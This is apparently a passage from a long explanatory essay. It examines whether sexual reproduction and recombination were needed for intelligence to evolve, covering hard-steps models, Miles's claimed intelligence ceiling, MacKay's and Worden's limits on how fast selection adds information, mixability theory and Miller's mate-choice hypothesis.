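Two of the lists, including Carter's later one, contained sexual reproduction. Mills and colleagues combine it with the origin of complex cells, because the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. Even if sex was a hard step on the way to humans, we still wouldn't know what it contributes to intelligence.

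The five popular candidates seem to fit the model. Each appears to have happened only once, and on average they are 0.84 billion years apart. But Mills and colleagues doubt that any of them was hard, because a likely event can also look unique:

- **The evidence may have vanished.** Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, descend from bacteria that an ancient cell took in. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had taken in different bacteria roughly 100 million years ago. It has only two known relatives with the same equipment, and if all three had died out long ago we would probably never have heard of them.
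- **The first success may have prevented others.** Once one group of organisms fills a niche, it can outcompete any newcomers that start to evolve the same ability.
- **The first success may have changed the planet.** Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later filled the air with it.

They also suggest why we evolved so late. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of today's level. Carter's argument assumed that nothing delayed evolution, but if low oxygen did, intelligent life could have been quite likely to evolve once there was enough. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, describe another rival explanation,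 that frequent catastrophes kept setting evolution back.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each transition might well have waited for the right conditions, but that this leaves two things unexplained. The gaps between transitions are roughly equal to one another and to the time the Earth has left, which would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. We also see no sign of other civilisations, so something must make them rare. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing it by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If there were no hard steps, oxygen should be common on the older ones.

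The coincidence Hanson describes favours the model, though it involves only five events. But even if the model is correct, it describes only how long unguided evolution takes to get through the hard steps. A hard step is an origin requirement, and engineers are descended from organisms that have already met it, so they don't have to wait for complex cells to evolve before making a computer.

### From blind selection to engineering

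Some writers draw the opposite lesson from evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if a blind process could produce intelligence, engineers who can look ahead should be able to do so too. He compared this with birds and bats showing that flight was possible. Chalmers has defended a similar argument. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, the success of evolution shows that the problem can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, engineers produce intelligence by running evolution on a computer.

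Shulman and Bostrom estimated what running evolution would take. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵, and supposed that a computer has to simulate a billion years of their activity in a single year. With a very simple model of a neuron, which needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second, that comes to

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{37}\ \text{operations per second}$$

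Their full range, which allows for different levels of detail, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. A million of Nvidia's H100 processors could reach about 10²¹ at most.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites that were also evolving. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. The million processors fall short of the simple estimate by 16 factors of ten, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the plan is feasible.

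Hannun still thinks that AI researchers have neglected evolutionary methods, because most of the computation behind human intelligence happened during evolution rather than within a person's lifetime. He suggests starting a simulation with something like the first multicellular organisms, which are simple enough to imitate. This would skip billions of years of earlier evolution. He concedes that evolutionary algorithms have brought only limited improvements to machine learning. The systems that have advanced most since he wrote learned mainly through training, so machine intelligence doesn't seem to depend on repeating evolution.

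### What our own existence can tell us

Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet, because planets without intelligence have no observers. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

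How much we can infer from our existence depends on a disputed question about probability. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them and learn that your room is among the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms if the coin had landed heads, but only one person in a hundred if it had landed tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you learn your room number, so the two results are equally likely afterwards.

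With the second assumption added, our existence strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more people like us would exist if it did. If the alternative is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, this evidence would outweigh almost anything a biologist could find. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this may seem objectionable. The same assumption would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that idea any chance at all beforehand.

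Under self-sampling alone, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but other facts about life on Earth are. We were bound to find that intelligence evolved in our own lineage, but not that crows and octopuses are clever too. These animals evolved their abilities separately from ours, so getting from a wormlike ancestor with simple nerves to tool use and good memory was probably not extremely hard.

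This evidence is limited because the shared ancestor may itself have been lucky. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use inherited light-sensitive proteins, and some hidden feature of early neurons may have been just as important for brains. A crow's brain might also be unable to evolve into anything like ours. Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily from there, it takes one more hard step, or the common ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

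The hard-steps model suggests that there was probably at most one hard step between apes and us. If there were four hard steps in four billion years, and the last one produced humans, the chance that any of the other three also happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 6/4,000, or 0.5 per cent. The fact that no other species has reached our level isn't strong evidence that there was even one hard step in that period, because humans may have taken the niche and driven their nearest rivals to extinction.

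Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. The argument still needs the premise that engineers can do what evolution did, and the fact that intelligence evolved can't establish that. But engineers can study brains and compare their machines with existing intelligent beings, while evolution worked without either.

### Miles's argument for a ceiling

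James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that natural selection can't produce anything cleverer than us, on any planet, however long it continues. His argument has five steps:

1. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, and cheating breaks up large groups. Wildebeest gather in tens of thousands, baboons live in groups of up to about 200, and chimpanzees rarely exceed 100.
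2. Advanced reasoning requires learning passed down through generations and a complex division of labour, which small groups can't support. The need for stable groups therefore keeps animal intelligence low.
3. Language, in brains complex enough for shared ideas, broke this limit once, in one species out of more than a billion. Humans could then cooperate in thousands or millions.
4. Since then, culture has held human groups together instead of kinship, so natural selection has nothing left to act on.
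5. Natural selection therefore can't make us more intelligent, and the same would happen to any other species that reached this point.

Miles expects aliens to have an average IQ of about 100, though they might have much better technology. But the average is 100 because test designers set it there, not because it is a natural constant.

The evidence on group size is more mixed than he suggests. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does. Neither result suggests that groups generally shrink as brains grow. Cheating can also favour intelligence, since animals that spot cheats will do better than those that don't. And group stability can't be what limits intelligence in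 octopuses, since most of them live alone. Shulman and Bostrom mention simpler limits, such as the energy a brain uses, the time it takes to mature, and short lives that leave little time to benefit from learning.

Miles makes a better case that advanced reasoning needs large groups. Nobody invents calculus alone from nothing, and writing and schools let each generation start from what earlier ones knew. This explains why human *knowledge* grew so quickly after language appeared, but it doesn't show that small groups keep each animal's ability low. Our ancestors lived in small bands while their brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. If language caused that growth, it did so over a very long period rather than in a single leap from one ceiling to another.

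### Language as a major transition

Miles supports the claim about language by citing John Maynard Smith. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major changes in how living things store and pass on information. These include the first chromosomes, the genetic code, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular bodies and colonies such as those of ants. The eighth is the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Miles infers that human intelligence can't lie on the same scale as that of other primates.

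Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also observed that after many transitions, things that once reproduced independently can do so only as parts of something larger. A liver cell can't live and reproduce on its own, though its distant ancestors did. Mills and colleagues point out that language doesn't fit this pattern, because people who speak still reproduce as individuals. Biologists who have revised the list around this idea leave language out. They also say that the list was never meant to show which events human intelligence required.

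Language may still have been extremely important. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as one of two bottlenecks in the history of life, along with the genetic code. But its place on the 1995 list isn't evidence of a sudden break. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study which found that all our higher cognitive abilities have precursors in other animals. They say most differences between species are differences of degree.

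### Whether culture ended natural selection

Miles's fourth step is the weakest. Natural selection continues as long as people differ genetically in ways that affect how many surviving children they have. Belonging to a nation of strangers doesn't change that. Miles says that selection among individuals is nearly always more powerful than selection among groups, so replacing family groups with cultural ones shouldn't stop natural selection.

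Culture has sometimes caused natural selection. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, and so did most of our ancestors. When people began keeping cattle, goats and camels, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genetic variants responsible spread in several parts of the world within the last 10,000 years.

Recent genetic studies have found many more examples. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from people living today with DNA from more than 8,000 ancient people from Europe and western Asia, spanning about 14,000 years. They identified 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably made a variant more or less common. Combinations of variants that are now associated with higher intelligence test scores and more schooling also became more common. This doesn't prove that people were becoming more intelligent,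 because nobody knows how those variants affected farmers who had no schools or tests. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that selection on human traits ended when culture began.

Selection can also work in the other direction. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling had fewer children, and those variants became rarer over the period. The change was tiny, and years of schooling are only a rough guide to intelligence, but the finding suggests a more modest version of Miles's view, that modern societies may no longer favour higher intelligence.

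That version doesn't imply a universal maximum. It would explain why one species stopped near its present level, but a species whose most intelligent members kept having more children than the rest could continue to improve. An average IQ of 100 also doesn't appear to be close to a biological limit, since many people score far above it. A population could average 130 with the kinds of brains that already exist.

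### Why the ceiling would not apply to machines

Even if all five of Miles's steps were correct, they would limit only what natural selection can produce. The heaviest flying birds today weigh about 20 kilograms, partly because as a bird's weight increases, the power it needs to fly rises faster than the power its muscles can supply. A large airliner can fly at hundreds of tonnes because its designers used engines instead of muscles.

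Miles's two ceilings have similar causes. The first exists because clever animals have to live with others that might cheat them, but a computer doesn't need a stable troop to survive. The second exists because greater intelligence no longer leads to more children, but engineers can test each new machine and keep the changes that make it better at reasoning, whether or not those changes would help anything reproduce. They can also give a machine more memory or processors, while a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on food.

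Some limits apply to any intelligent system. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and some problems require more steps than any computer could complete. None of these limits puts the maximum at the human level, and it would be surprising if the maximum happened to fall there.

Miles restricts his conclusion to what the universe can reach "naturally", and his essay also warns about artificial general intelligence. He fears that if engineers imitate biology, the odds are a billion to one against their machines being compassionate, because only one species in a billion escaped what the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "a world without compassion". This calculation is unsound because most of those species, like beetles and worms, had no chance of becoming compassionate, and engineers don't choose their designs by picking a species at random. Still, his warning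 makes sense only if machines could have general intelligence without the transition that he thinks produced ours.

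## Why sexual reproduction may be needed to evolve complex organisms

Two of the eight lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compared include sexual reproduction. Population geneticists have an explanation for why complex organisms may need it. A complex body needs long genetic instructions, and every copy of them contains new errors. A lineage that never mixes genes from different individuals may be unable to improve long instructions quickly, or even to keep them intact.

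In genetics, sex means that two cells, such as an egg and a sperm, fuse to form a new individual. Each egg or sperm that individual makes then carries a mixture of the genes it inherited from its two parents, and this mixing is called recombination. An asexual parent usually produces exact genetic copies of itself, apart from new mutations. According to *Why bother?*, all mammals and birds reproduce sexually, while only a few dozen species of reptiles, amphibians and fish, and roughly 0.1 per cent of flowering plants, do without sex. As with milk and ear bones, common descent could explain much of this pattern, so the argument that complex organisms need sex to evolve has to be based on what recombination does.

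### The cost of sex

The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that sex ought to be a losing strategy, as *Not Just a Theory* explains. If each female leaves two surviving offspring, a sexual female has, on average, one daughter and one son, while an asexual female has two daughters. If fathers do nothing to help raise the young, the ratio of asexual to sexual females doubles every generation. If one female in a thousand were asexual at first, about half would be after ten generations. Biologists call this disadvantage the twofold cost of sex.

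Sex also breaks up good combinations of genes as soon as it has produced them, which is why Nick Lane's *Life Ascending* calls it "the most peculiar randomiser of successful genes known".

Mathematical models have shown that sex need not increase variation, and that more variation need not increase fitness. For example, if variants that make a plant taller or shorter are already scattered at random through a population, shuffling them again does not change the range of heights. These findings challenge the usual explanation for sex, which is that the benefits of the variety it creates outweigh its disadvantages.

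Feigel, Englander and Engel (2009), in *Sex Is Always Well Worth Its Two-Fold Cost*, describe a model in which sex spreads even though it halves fitness. The organisms in the model can sense the sexual state of those around them and respond by changing sex or moving. This may help explain how sex began, but most animals can't switch sex so freely, and biologists still disagree about why asexual mutants don't take over. That disagreement is about why sex persists from one generation to the next, whereas the argument that complex organisms need sex to evolve is about what a lineage loses over thousands of generations without it.

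### Good mutations that compete

Suppose a useful mutation arises in one bacterium and a different one in another. If the bacteria never exchange genes, no descendant can inherit both. The two clones compete, one dies out, and its mutation has to occur again in the surviving clone. With recombination, a single descendant can inherit both mutations.

In the biologist Adi Livnat's summary, Ronald Fisher (1930) and Hermann Muller (1932) argued that sex lets beneficial variants of different genes spread in parallel, while an asexual population has to accumulate them one after another. If each of ten mutations takes a thousand generations to spread, an asexual population needs about ten thousand generations and a sexual one might need little more than one thousand. The advantage is largest when useful mutations are common, because rare mutations can each finish spreading before the next appears.

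### Muller's ratchet

Harmful mutations are a more serious problem. In 1964 Muller described how they accumulate in a finite population without recombination. If by chance none of the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations leaves offspring, the population loses its best genomes for good. The remaining clones can only keep their mutations or add more, except in the very rare case where a second mutation exactly reverses the first. The same thing then happens to the next-best group, and the losses add up like the clicks of a ratchet, which turns only one way.

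John Haigh worked out in 1978 how many individuals belong to the best group:

$$n_0 = N e^{-U/s}$$

Here *N* is the size of the population, *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, and *s* is the fraction by which each one reduces fitness. With 10,000 individuals, a *U* of 0.1 and an *s* of 0.02, the best group has about 67 members and may last for some time. If the working part of the genome doubles in length, *U* rises to 0.2 and the group's expected size falls below one, so the ratchet turns quickly. The ratchet matters for complexity because a longer genome needs a larger population to escape it.

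Recombination can restore combinations of genes that a population has lost. If one parent has a harmful mutation in one gene and the other parent has one in a different gene, some of their children will inherit neither. By the late 1980s, according to PBS, one of the two leading explanations of sex was that it purges damaging mutations, an idea championed by Alexey Kondrashov. In his version, each additional mutation does more harm than the last, so the deaths of a few heavily mutated individuals remove many mutations at once.

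### The error threshold

Even an enormous population has a limit. The chemist Manfred Eigen found it in the 1970s while studying the first self-copying molecules, and Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that a genome has *L* sites and that each one mutates with probability *u* when the genome is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is about *e*^(−*Lu*). If only the better half of each generation breeds, selection can keep the breeders identical to the ideal genome as long as more than half of the copies are perfect:

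$$e^{-Lu} > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad L < \frac{\ln 2}{u} \approx \frac{0.69}{u}$$

Above a certain genome length, errors arise faster than selection can remove them. Eigen called the result an error catastrophe. In mammals, the mutation rate is around 10⁻⁸ per site per generation, which gives a limit of about 69 million sites.

The limit depends on the error rate, so a lineage can also raise it by copying more accurately. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes about two errors in every ten billion letters of DNA per generation. At that rate the limit would be 3.5 billion sites, more than the whole human genome. It's harder for a mammal to keep the rate per generation that low, because its cells copy their DNA many times between one fertilised egg and the next.

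### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay put both problems, improving a genome and preserving it, into one simple model. It appears in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). The rules are:

1. A genome is a string of *G* bits, each in a good state or a bad state.
2. An individual's fitness is the number of good bits it has.
3. In each generation the population doubles by reproduction, and then the less fit half dies.
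4. Copying flips each bit with probability *m*.
5. Without recombination, a child is a copy of one parent, plus mutations. With recombination, each bit comes from one of two parents at random, and then mutations occur.

The better half of a bell curve has a mean about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, so selection makes faster progress when individuals vary more. The two versions of the model get this variation from different sources.

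Without recombination, all new variation comes from mutation. An average of *mG* bits flip in each child, which allows selection to add about √(*mG*) good bits per generation. But when most bits are already good, most flips do damage. If *f* is the fraction of good bits, the net gain per generation is

$$\sqrt{mG} \;-\; mG(2f-1)$$

When the genome is nearly perfect, the best mutation rate is a quarter of a flip per child, which gains a quarter of a good bit per generation. MacKay counts this as half a bit of information, because going from random bits to perfect ones adds only *G*/2 good bits but supplies *G* bits of information. Averaged over the whole progression from random to perfect, the gain is at most about one bit per generation. If *mG* is greater than 1, gain and loss balance before the genome is nearly perfect. The largest genome that the population can maintain is therefore of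 order 1/*m*.

With recombination, shuffling creates new differences in every generation. If good and bad bits are scattered at random, the number of good bits varies between individuals much as the number of heads varies when people toss *G* coins each. The spread is therefore proportional to √*G*. After allowing for the variation that selection has just removed, the net gain is

$$0.62\sqrt{G f(1-f)} \;-\; mG(2f-1)$$

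When half the bits are good and mutation is negligible, this is about 0.31√*G* good bits per generation. Gain and loss now balance at a *G* of order 1/*m*², which is far larger than 1/*m* when *m* is small.

For a genome of 100 million bits, √*G* is 10,000, and the model gives these approximate results:

| | Without recombination | With recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Generations from random to nearly perfect | 100 million | 25,000 |
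| Average information gained per generation | 1 bit | 4,000 bits |
| Errors per genome per generation that selection can offset | about 1 | of order 10,000 |
| Largest genome if *m* is 10⁻⁸ | of order 10⁸ bits | of order 10¹⁶ bits |

At an intermediate error rate, with *m* at 10⁻⁵, each child has about a thousand new errors. The equations predict that the population with recombination will settle at about 98 per cent good bits and the one without it at about 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

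MacKay's rules favour rapid progress. Both versions of every bit are common from the start, so the population doesn't have to wait for good mutations. Selection always keeps the fittest individuals, whereas many deaths in nature are accidents. The population must also be much larger than √*G*, because selection on any single bit is so weak that chance would otherwise outweigh it. The model's main assumption is that each good bit adds to fitness independently of the others.

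### The speed-limit dispute

Motoo Kimura had argued in 1961 that natural selection can add at most about one bit of information per generation. In 1995 Robert Worden published an argument that this kind of limit holds even for sexual populations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used Worden's limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) to calculate how much meaningful information the human genome could contain:

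1. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has reduced the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. For mammals, the figure is about one bit per generation.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A mild mutation isn't cheaper to remove than a severe one, since it spreads to more individuals before it kills one of them.
3. Mammals make about one copying error per 10⁸ bases, the letters of DNA.
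4. Selection can therefore maintain at most about 10⁸ meaningful bases. At two bits each, this is 25 megabytes.

A commenter called Jeff referred Yudkowsky to MacKay's results. Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children and the better half of the population survived, but it didn't reproduce his limit. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could support grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, as MacKay's model predicts.

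Yudkowsky identifies the mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Each mutation may lead to one death, but one death can remove many mutations. Suppose individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average. With random mating, the standard deviation is about 100, so if the worse half dies, the average falls by about 80. Selection can then offset about 80 new mutations per individual in each generation, rather than one.

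This result depends on recombination, which keeps producing individuals with unusually many or unusually few mutations. Without recombination, both Eigen and MacKay would predict a limit of roughly 10⁸ bases. Yudkowsky's calculation is therefore a better estimate for a clonal mammal than for a real one.

Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still held that evolution is slow. He noted that people have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes, that nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and that dogs show no sign of being more complex than dinosaurs. But these observations are about what evolution has done, and a population may gain information far more slowly than it could.

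### What to count as information

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, replied that MacKay had measured the wrong thing. MacKay counts good positions in the genome, but Worden objects that no observer could tell which ones are good. Worden counts only genetic information that shows in the organism's body or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights halves. When each pair has *n* offspring, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three for sixteen.

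Worden's measure also applies to MacKay's model, so the difference in definitions doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose each of the 100 million bits controls a separate visible trait, like eye colour. Each trait starts out evenly split between two versions, and by the end nearly everyone has the better one. By Worden's measure, the species has gained about 100 million bits in 25,000 generations, far more than his limit allows. If his limit holds for real organisms, it must be because their genes don't work like MacKay's bits.

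Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, offer a more general analysis. They run evolution in theory with selection and without it, and measure in bits how far apart the two sets of likely outcomes are. They prove that the gain per generation can't exceed

$$k N C$$

where *N* is the size of the population and *C* measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. This limit is *N* times higher than the earlier ones, partly because selection acts separately on every member of the population. A population can approach it only when selection on each gene is weak. Kimura and Worden found much lower limits because they left out chance, which amounts to assuming strong selection.

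For a population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would equal a tenth of the capacity of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. Their result refutes Worden's limit as a general law but doesn't show that real species approach MacKay's speed.

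The formula also understates the importance of sex, because *k* differs only by a factor of two between sexual and asexual populations. The two kinds of population differ more in how close they can get to their limits. In simulations with 10,000 genes, Hledík and colleagues found that populations without recombination maintained less information for any given amount of variation in fitness.

### A message in the flies

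Watkins defines the information by what a breeder could write into a genome. Alice, a geneticist in prison, wants to send Bob a message. She can't edit DNA, but she can catch fruit flies and choose which ones breed. After many generations she releases them, and Bob catches a single fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The longest message she can send reliably measures how precisely selection can specify one organism. Bob is allowed only one fly because the instructions for building a fly have to be present in each fly, not spread across the population.

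Watkins finds that if the flies reproduce asexually, the longest message is of order log(*N*)/*u* bits, even if Alice breeds each generation from the single best fly. If they reproduce sexually, it is of order 1/*u*² bits, provided the population is larger than about 1/(4*u*). For a mutation rate of one in a thousand, Alice needs at least 250 sexual flies. An asexual population would need on the order of *e*¹⁰⁰⁰ flies to carry as long a message, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

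Alice can send the longer message only if she spreads it thinly over a very long genome. Many unreliable sites can together carry a reliable message, much as a telephone call stays intelligible on a noisy line if the speaker repeats everything. Watkins calls such arrangements "distributed genetic codes" in a later talk, *Precision of adaptation*. Hledík and colleagues simulated something similar with only 40 individuals and 1,000 genes. Selection added less than a tenth of a bit to any one gene, but the genes together held 88 bits. Many human traits, including height, do depend on thousands of small genetic effects. Both calculations, however, treat each site's contribution as independent of the others.

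### When genes depend on one another

Worden mainly objects that such independence is "absurd". Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, and a single change can ruin it. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. In a complex organ such as an eye or a brain, many parts must fit together.

This objection is easy to answer if the genes' effects on fitness multiply, as they do in Hledík and colleagues' simulations. The logarithm of fitness is then a sum. MacKay's rule keeps the fitter half of the population, and that half contains the same individuals whether they are ranked by fitness or by its logarithm. The objection is harder to answer when one gene determines which version of another gene is good.

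*Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) gives equations for such a case. It groups MacKay's bits into pairs and counts a pair as good if its bits match (00 or 11) and bad if they differ. If selection has raised the share of good pairs to 60 per cent, with 30 per cent 00 and 30 per cent 11, half of the bits at each position are still 0. After recombination, all four combinations are therefore equally common and only 50 per cent of pairs are good. Recombination has removed the entire gain from selection, while a clone would have kept its good pairs.

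The result is different if one kind of good pair is more common than the other. Suppose 50 per cent of pairs are 00, 10 per cent are 11 and 40 per cent are bad. After recombination, 49 per cent are 00 and 9 per cent are 11, so 58 per cent are good and 00 is still 40 points ahead. Selection then widens the lead in every generation. Once nearly all pairs are 00, recombination does no harm, because any 0 fits with any other. Strong interactions can therefore delay a sexual population without stopping it.

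A sexual population can also get stuck with a worse combination of genes. If 11 later becomes much better than 00, the first few individuals with 11 will mostly mate with carriers of 00 and have some children with mismatched bits. Hledík and colleagues note that recombination can be a disadvantage when adaptation depends on particular combinations of genes. Misevic, Kouyos and Bonhoeffer (2009) simulated populations with complicated gene interactions in *Predicting the Evolution of Sex on Complex Fitness Landscapes* and found that the standard theoretical conditions poorly predicted whether sex would evolve.

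MacKay assumed only that the effects of small changes to an existing genome approximately add up. This is reasonable for changes to the size of a brain region or the timing of its growth, where many genes each have a small influence, but it poorly describes how the first nerve cell or the first working version of a new protein arose. His model is therefore stronger evidence that sex speeds up the tuning of a complex organism than that sex is needed for its parts to evolve in the first place.

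### Why sex favours good mixers

Interactions between genes may also help explain why sex is useful. In *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) argue that selection in a sexual population favours gene variants that perform well in many different combinations, rather than the best combinations of genes. They call this property mixability, and measure it by averaging the fitness of all the genotypes that include a variant, counting each genotype equally.

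The following invented example has two genes with three variants each. The numbers are the percentages of individuals that survive to breed:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Mixability of the A variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 100 | 20 | 20 | 47 |
| **A2** | 20 | 90 | 90 | 67 |
| **A3** | 20 | 90 | 90 | 67 |

The best combination is A1 with B1, but A1 does badly in any other combination. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common at the start. In an asexual population, A1B1 individuals have A1B1 offspring, which survive better than any others. A1B1 individuals make up about 86 per cent of the population after 30 generations and eventually take over.

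In a sexual population, each child gets each gene from one of its two parents at random. Most children with A1 also get B2 or B3, and four out of five of those die. A1 falls from 33 per cent of the population to about 6 per cent in six generations, and B1 falls with it. The population ends up with variants that work with one another in any combination, and 90 per cent of children survive, though 100 per cent was possible.

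The Simons Foundation's *why sex* (2010) reports that simulations by Livnat, Papadimitriou and their colleagues found the same trade-off, with sex doing worse than asexual reproduction at raising average fitness but better at raising mixability. The outcome in the table also depends on the starting point, because if A1 and B1 were already common, they would meet often enough to win even with sex. Livnat and colleagues say that sex favors mixability during the evolutionary transient, while a population is still changing, and that breaking up good combinations is essential to this effect.

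Mixability could help a lineage build something complex because a gene variant that has done well in many genetic combinations may also do well in combinations that don't exist yet. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested this with simulated populations of 2,000 and 16 genes with two variants each, which gives 65,536 possible genotypes. They compared two variants of one gene, one of which had about 1 per cent higher mixability across all genotypes. A single generation sampled only 4.3 per cent of the genotypes, but the variant with higher mixability spread more than the other in 58 per cent of trials.

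That is only slightly better than a coin toss, but the difference between the variants was small and selection had one generation to act. When one variant was at least 8 per cent better and the simulation removed other sources of chance, the better mixer spread more in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. Vasylenko and colleagues compare this to statistical sampling, because recombination picks combinations roughly at random and a variant's performance in a few of them is a fair guide to its performance in the rest. They add that this applies only to new combinations of existing variants, not to combinations with future mutations.

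*Sex, mixability, and modularity* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2010), by the same group, argues that sex is the reason genes have separate effects on fitness at all. If so, this partly answers Worden, since a long history of recombination would tend to produce genes that behave more like MacKay's independent bits. Genes in a lineage that had never had sex would not have been selected to work in changing combinations with other genes, so it might be harder to alter one without disrupting others.

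### Recombination as an origin requirement

None of these arguments proves that a complex brain can't evolve without recombination. The argument from speed depends on how much information selection can add per generation, which is disputed. Worden thinks the brain can gain less than one bit per generation, with or without sex. On his view, the roughly 80,000 generations in two million years of human evolution added less than 10 kilobytes of design to an already elaborate brain. An asexual population could in principle gain that much in the same time. If MacKay is closer to the truth, an asexual population would fall far behind a sexual one in tuning any trait that depends on thousands of genes.

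The argument from maintenance is stronger, because the ratchet and the error threshold don't depend on the speed of evolution. Hledík and colleagues say that less than 15 per cent of the human genome, or up to 450 million bases, is under detectable selection. Eigen's limit for a clone with a mammal's mutation rate, if half of each generation breeds, is about 69 million bases. A clonal mammal could therefore be several times over the limit. But many of those bases can change without much harm, and several-fold more accurate copying would close the gap. At a given mutation rate, recombination allows a much larger genome, and a lineage without it would need another way to keep errors down.

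Genome size and brain complexity are different things. The human genome can hold about six billion bits, too few to list each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Genes instead specify how the brain grows and learns, and nobody knows how short a genome could be and still do this.

At most, these arguments show that minds need recombination to evolve by natural selection. If a whole species gave up sex, as the ancestors of some clonal animals did, its existing members would be no less intelligent, though Muller's ratchet might slowly add harmful mutations to their descendants' genomes.

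Sex is also just one way to recombine genes. Bacteria have no regular sexual cycle, but they pick up DNA from their surroundings, from viruses, and from other bacteria by direct contact. *Why bother?* describes these exchanges as a substitute for sex. They can bring two useful mutations together in one cell, or replace a damaged gene with a working copy, which slows Muller's ratchet. But they usually transfer only a small part of the genome, in one direction and at irregular intervals, whereas sex reshuffles the whole genome. Bacteria show that genes from separate lineages can combine without eggs, sperm or two sexes, but their genomes are mostly a few million bases long, so it's unclear whether occasional exchange could maintain a genome the size of ours.

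## Evidence on sex and intelligence from sexual selection and clonal animals

Recombination would help a lineage evolve a liver as much as a brain. But sex might be more closely connected to intelligence, because sexual animals have to find and win mates, and clever ones may be better at it. Animal lineages that have lost sexual reproduction also provide useful evidence, since a lineage that needed sex to stay intelligent should become less intelligent without it.

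### Miller's hypothesis about mate choice

Charles Darwin used the term sexual selection for the evolution of traits that help an animal win mates, even if they make it less likely to survive, such as the peacock's tail. In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that much of the human mind evolved this way. Music, humour and storytelling take time and energy and do little to help people survive. People also know tens of thousands of words, far more than they need for hunting or cooking. And our ancestors' brains grew during long periods when their stone tools hardly changed, which is odd if better tools caused the growth.

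Miller's main explanation of why anyone would prefer a clever mate goes as follows:

1. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, which a prospective mate can't see.
2. Thousands of genes help to build a brain, so a mutation almost anywhere in the genome may impair it.
3. A witty or inventive person therefore probably has fewer harmful mutations than average.
4. People who prefer such mates tend to have healthier children, who inherit both the abilities and the preference for them.

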